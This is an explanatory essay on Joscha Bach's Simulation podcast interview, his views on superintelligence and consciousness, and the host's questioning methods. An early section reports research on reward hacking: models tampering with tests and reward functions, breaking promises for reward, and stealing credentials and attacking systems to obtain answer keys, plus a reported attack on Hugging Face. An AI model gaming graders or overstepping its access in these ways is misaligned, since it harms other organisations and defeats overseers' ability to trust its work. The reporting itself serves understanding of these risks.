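Developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automatic, scores the model's work and training strengthens whatever scored well. Models often learn to cheat, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviewed cases in which they tampered with tests or hunted for leaked answers. In one 2025 experiment, a model cheated in 80 per cent of attempts, and still did so in 70 per cent when the prompt asked it not to reward hack. Studies conflict on whether more capable models cheat more often, but the methods models use to cheat have become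 more sophisticated.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about their grader, because cheating alone doesn't show that a model seeks reward. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between finishing a task and keeping a promise.

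They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training, none of which had been given safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. This is good evidence that training can produce something like what Bach's first assumption describes, at least in models that haven't had safety training.

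In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a large Claude model on 80 tasks that they knew it could cheat on. The model became willing to tamper with its own reward function. In simulations, it also stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It seemed well behaved where there was no obvious grader, and they found no sign of self-preservation or of seeking reward beyond the current task.

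So trained models do take shortcuts, but the shortcuts can involve a lot of work and harm other people. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on a test. This evidence doesn't directly test the theorem, which is about a superintelligence that can rewrite its own rewards at will.

### Why should it serve people?

Two minutes after the theorem, the notes include the question "Imagine you build an AI that is way smarter, why SHOULD it serve us?" without an answer. In MicroPsi's terms, the machine would help people only if doing so met one of its needs, and a machine that could edit its needs might remove that one. Everitt and colleagues' result offers some hope, since a machine that already cared about people would have a reason to go on caring. But its makers would first have to give it that goal.

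Bach thought people aren't generally intelligent on their own and depend on generations of specialists who talked to each other. He said social media "done right" would make people's contributions work like thoughts in a single mind and eventually create a global brain. He also said that Gaia, the Earth as one living being, "doesn't exist but it would be very useful to have one".

He thought present society was a long way from that. Early in the interview, he blamed its instability on a failure to handle the consequences of the internet bringing down the society of the Industrial Revolution. He also saw a conflict between organising principles and systems aimed at infinite growth. Later he said society is optimised for short games. The single word "tumors" also appears in the notes, perhaps referring to parts that grow at the expense of the whole. The notes include hardly any evidence for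 these sweeping claims.

The notes contain no date for AGI. Towards the end, Bach said that outcomes are very difficult to predict.

### Bach's position in 2026

By 2026 Bach was running the California Institute for Machine Consciousness (CIMC), which he founded. Its central idea is the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis, which he discussed in a talk that year (Lifeboat Foundation, *Joscha Bach delivers “The Machine Consciousness Hypothesis” at Future Day 2026*). *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (Fitz, 2025) defines it as the claim that consciousness is a function of computational systems capable of second-order perception, whatever they are made of.

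This is close to what Bach told Saakyan, with more emphasis on what consciousness does. He now describes consciousness as a simple process that keeps a self-organising mind coherent. He also argues that an unconscious agent with exactly the same behaviour might have to be more complicated, which would explain why evolution produced conscious ones. This is a guess about engineering, since nobody has built both kinds of agent and compared them.

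Bach doesn't think current language models are conscious. In a 2025 talk, he said that they only simulate experience, using what people have written about it, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Joscha Bach presents “Machine Consciousness and Beyond”*. This seems to conflict with his view that only simulations can be conscious. The difference is presumably that a language model can reproduce a description of pain without having an observer who feels it.

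The main objection to his theory is that simulating a thing doesn't produce it. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. The neuroscientist Christof Koch favours integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system's physical parts affect each other. Under that theory, a program could copy everything a brain does and feel nothing, because the computer's chips are connected so differently. Nautilus' *What Counts as Consciousness* reports that Koch also doubts people could upload their minds.

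The reply is that a simulated calculator really adds, even though a simulated storm isn't wet. If consciousness is a way of processing information, as Bach believes, then simulating it would produce it too. There is some evidence that the relevant processing can arise in machines. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists, think a conscious machine would need a shared workspace that makes information available for flexible use, and the ability to monitor itself. They called it a landmark when researchers found something like that workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because nobody had designed the model to have one. Koch could accept the finding and still deny that the model feels anything, since he doesn't think the right processing is enough for consciousness.

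## How did Saakyan question his guests?

Saakyan asked broad, open questions and gave his guests a long time to answer. This suited Bach, who used more than half of his interview to explain how he thinks minds and reality work. But there is no sign that Saakyan asked him when AGI would arrive, how likely it was to go badly, or what evidence would change his mind.

### Ninety-eight minutes with Bach

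The timestamps in the show notes that Lifeboat Foundation reposted give the approximate time spent on each subject, since a conversation can change subject between timestamps.

| Subject | Minutes | Share of the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Mind, computation and the nature of reality | 52 | 53% |
| Society, the environment and social media | 28 | 28% |
| Superintelligence | 12 | 12% |
| Closing remarks | 4 | 4% |
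| Bach's career | 2 | 2% |

Saakyan introduced Bach in 19 seconds and then went straight to the state of the world. Within four minutes they were discussing the S-curve, a pattern of growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. In the notes, it appears beside a remark about industrial society and the internet. Anyone who expects a singularity has to consider whether and when AI progress will level off in this way, but superintelligence doesn't come up for another 50 minutes.

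The risks of AI got little time. The question of who would be in charge of a superintelligence came up at 53 minutes, and the conversation then returned to perception. Reward hacking came up at 89 minutes. The question of why a smarter AI should serve people came up at 91 minutes, and 68 seconds later the subject was human motivation. By contrast, 15 minutes into his debate with Goertzel, Liron Shapira was asking whether anything could be much smarter than people.

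### Questions without checkable answers

The note-taker labelled only two entries as questions, both presumably Saakyan's. One was an "accidental question" about psychedelics, which took about a minute. The other was "who's in charge of the super-intelligence". That could mean which company or government controls the machine, or which part of the machine makes its decisions. The phrase "single mind" comes next, so the second meaning probably came up.

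The line about why a smarter AI should serve people may not be Saakyan's. It is in quotation marks, as Bach's best lines are, while the two labelled questions are not. If Bach asked it rhetorically, Saakyan's only recorded question about superintelligence is about who is in charge.

Another quoted question was "is our universe efficiently implemented or inefficiently implemented?" It comes with an example about a processor in the video game Minecraft. Players have built working processors from the game's blocks, but these run far more slowly than the computer running the game. The point was presumably that any computer people build may be much less efficient than whatever underlies the universe, which would be hard to test.

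Saakyan collected questions and shared them with his audience. Under many episodes he linked to a "List of Thought-Provoking Questions", and he offered to pay listeners who designed merchandise to spread them. The feed on Metacast also includes "An Evening For Questions", in which his co-producer, Ori Shapira, spent 73 minutes on questions from viewers. When the team made its documentary about Jeffrey Epstein, it published a timeline, a decision tree and a list of questions, and asked viewers to add to them.

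He may have had favourite questions for guests too. According to Ambition Today, he and Siskar discussed the most beautiful thing in the world. Bach's interview ends with a remark that there would have to be a larger, harder-to-perceive pattern around us, and with the words "how would we know". That sounds like an answer to whether we live in a simulation, a natural last question for a show called Simulation. Two examples don't establish that he asked every guest the same things.

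A fixed list of questions could have been very useful. If Saakyan had asked every guest who worked on AI for the year by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive, listeners could have compared the answers and checked them later.

### Saakyan on his own method

As a guest on other programmes, Saakyan described an approach based on listening. He urged people to get past surface-level conversation and to show attention with their eyes, posture and even eyebrows. He thought his interviewees tended to take a big-picture view and to be open to ideas from all sides. His advice is sensible for getting someone to talk, but it doesn't help a listener judge whether what that person says is true.

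Saakyan was optimistic about technology. He said the series often returned to how ideas, people and technology connect, and that closer connections among people, and between people and technology, would take humanity to its next level. He wanted people to settle other planets and civilisation to work out how one person can gain something without depriving another. That last hope is closer to Goertzel's faith in cooperation than to Liron Shapira's picture of everyone competing on one game board.

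None of this is a forecast for AGI or a view on whether superintelligence would be safe. If Saakyan gave either, it was most likely in episode #584, in which Tristen Tyler Blake interviewed him, but the episode's published description covers only Blake's career.

Saakyan's interests may have influenced what he and Bach discussed. About half an hour in, they talked about dreams, and then about changing how one perceives the world rather than changing the world. Saakyan later discussed the dream analogy with Spira on the Rupert Spira Podcast. In May 2020, the text under his clip "Don't Feed Fear", which Metacast reproduces, called the outer world "a reflection of our inner world" and told listeners to transform themselves. But Bach's own work is about the mind, so he may have steered the conversation that way.

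### Other guests from AI and human enhancement

Four other guests worked on AI or on technology for the brain. None of their episode descriptions mentions AGI, and no written record of Saakyan's questions to them survives.

Siranush Babakhanova comes closest to transhumanism. Her episode has no number or date on the Xapiens site, but the slogan under it suggests it came out before 2020. She was then in her third year at MIT, studying physics and computer science and working in Edward Boyden's laboratory.

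The first symposium held by her club, Xapiens, was called "The Future of Homo Sapiens". In the announcement, the club predicted that technology and changes in ethics would greatly influence humanity's future "over the next several decades". It listed AI, neural enhancement, gene editing and solutions for ageing among the technologies that were making science fiction real. This was the club's view, and Babakhanova may have put it differently to Saakyan. The prediction is too vague to be wrong, so it would have been useful for Saakyan to ask what a brain implant would let a healthy person do that a phone doesn't.

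Boyden was the guest in #590, a 40-minute episode posted on 30 December 2019. He is a professor of neurotechnology and an inventor, but the episode is titled "Nature of Reality". If the title reflects the content, there was little time to discuss his inventions.

Arjun Bansal had the most direct experience of the AI industry among the guests. Saakyan recorded their 69-minute interview, "Future of AI", in August 2019, according to Simulation's *#595 Dr. Arjun Bansal* (2019). Bansal had co-founded Nervana, which offered a cloud platform for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Intel bought the company in 2016, and he became a vice president of its AI lab.

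The links under the episode lead to Intel's chips for training and running neural networks, and to software that runs the networks on encrypted data. Such software could let a hospital use a company's model to analyse a scan without showing the company the scan. Chips were a good subject for a 2019 interview about the future of AI, because much of the progress since then has depended on computing power. Bansal could have told Saakyan how quickly he expected training to get cheaper, and listeners could have checked his prediction within a year or two.

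Blake's own interview, #583, was posted on the same day as Boyden's, under the title "Computational Renaissance". He had founded the Machine Learning Society and the CO Network, both of which the description presents as custom social networks for speeding up science, technology and culture. Presumably he mainly argued that better connections between people would lead to faster discoveries. Bach had a similar hope for social media, and Saakyan's remarks about connection suggest that he would have agreed with both.

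### Dates, odds, mechanisms and tests

A forecast about AI is easier to judge if the interviewer asks when the event will occur, how likely it is, how it would happen, and what would show the forecast to be wrong. The interview with Bach is detailed enough to check whether Saakyan asked all four questions.

The Bach interview contains no date for AGI, and no sign that Saakyan asked for one. A date would have been useful even if Bach had been unsure of it, and asking for one need not have taken longer than the question about psychedelics. Goertzel gave dates, so listeners can check his forecasts against each other.

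Probabilities came up at 34 and 36 minutes, but only when Bach explained how a model gets closer to the truth. The notes contain no odds for any future event. Asking for odds doesn't always produce a useful answer. Goertzel, for example, told Liron Shapira that the chance of doom was pi per cent. But a guest who refuses to give a number usually has to explain why.

Saakyan let Bach explain mechanisms at length. One entry in the notes begins with the question "What is a model?", and over the next 20 minutes the conversation moved to motivation, brain chemistry and how neurons find patterns. Most of this was about the human mind. Bach had already built some of his theory into a program called MicroPsi, but it doesn't appear in the notes. Asking what the program could do and where it had failed would have brought the discussion back to machines.

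The notes contain nothing about what would prove Bach wrong. The Lebowski theorem was a good opportunity to ask, because it is a claim about every superintelligent system. Saakyan could have asked whether a machine that could hack its reward but didn't would refute the theorem. The answer would also have shown how seriously Bach meant the theorem.

He may have pressed Bach on some of these points without the note-taker recording it. However, the theorem and the question about serving people took just over three minutes in total, which left time for a few follow-ups but not for a thorough argument.

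### What a friendly interview gains and loses

The best argument for Saakyan's approach is that a guest's claims often depend on each other. Bach's joke about a lazy superintelligence makes more sense to someone who knows his theory of motivation. Before telling it, he had explained that needs compete and that "neurons get fed if you regulate what you want to regulate", meaning roughly that the brain rewards its cells for keeping the body's needs in balance. An interviewer who began by attacking the joke might never have heard the theory behind it.

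Guests may also be more candid when they aren't defending themselves. Bach described scientists and philosophers as mostly confused people who are humble but have no answers. In a debate, an opponent could easily have turned that remark against him.

This way of questioning can leave doubtful claims unchallenged. Eight minutes into Bach's interview, the notes include the statement that carbon sequestration "involves not burning any carbon at all". Sequestration normally means capturing carbon dioxide and storing it, so either Bach was making an unusual argument or the note-taker garbled it. Less than two minutes later, the conversation had moved on to economic growth.

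The problem is more serious when a guest accuses someone. The description of #569 states as fact that Zach Vorhies, a former YouTube engineer, "discovered their AI censorship weapons" while working for Google. The next guest was Maryam Henein, a journalist whose description credits her with "exposing techno-fascism". Saakyan then hosted both in a round table with Ori Shapira. The three episodes last three hours and 42 minutes, and the guest list includes nobody from Google and no independent expert on content moderation. Saakyan may have asked for evidence during the recordings, and the guests may have written their own biographies. But he published the accusation as the show's own statement, without adding that Google might dispute it.
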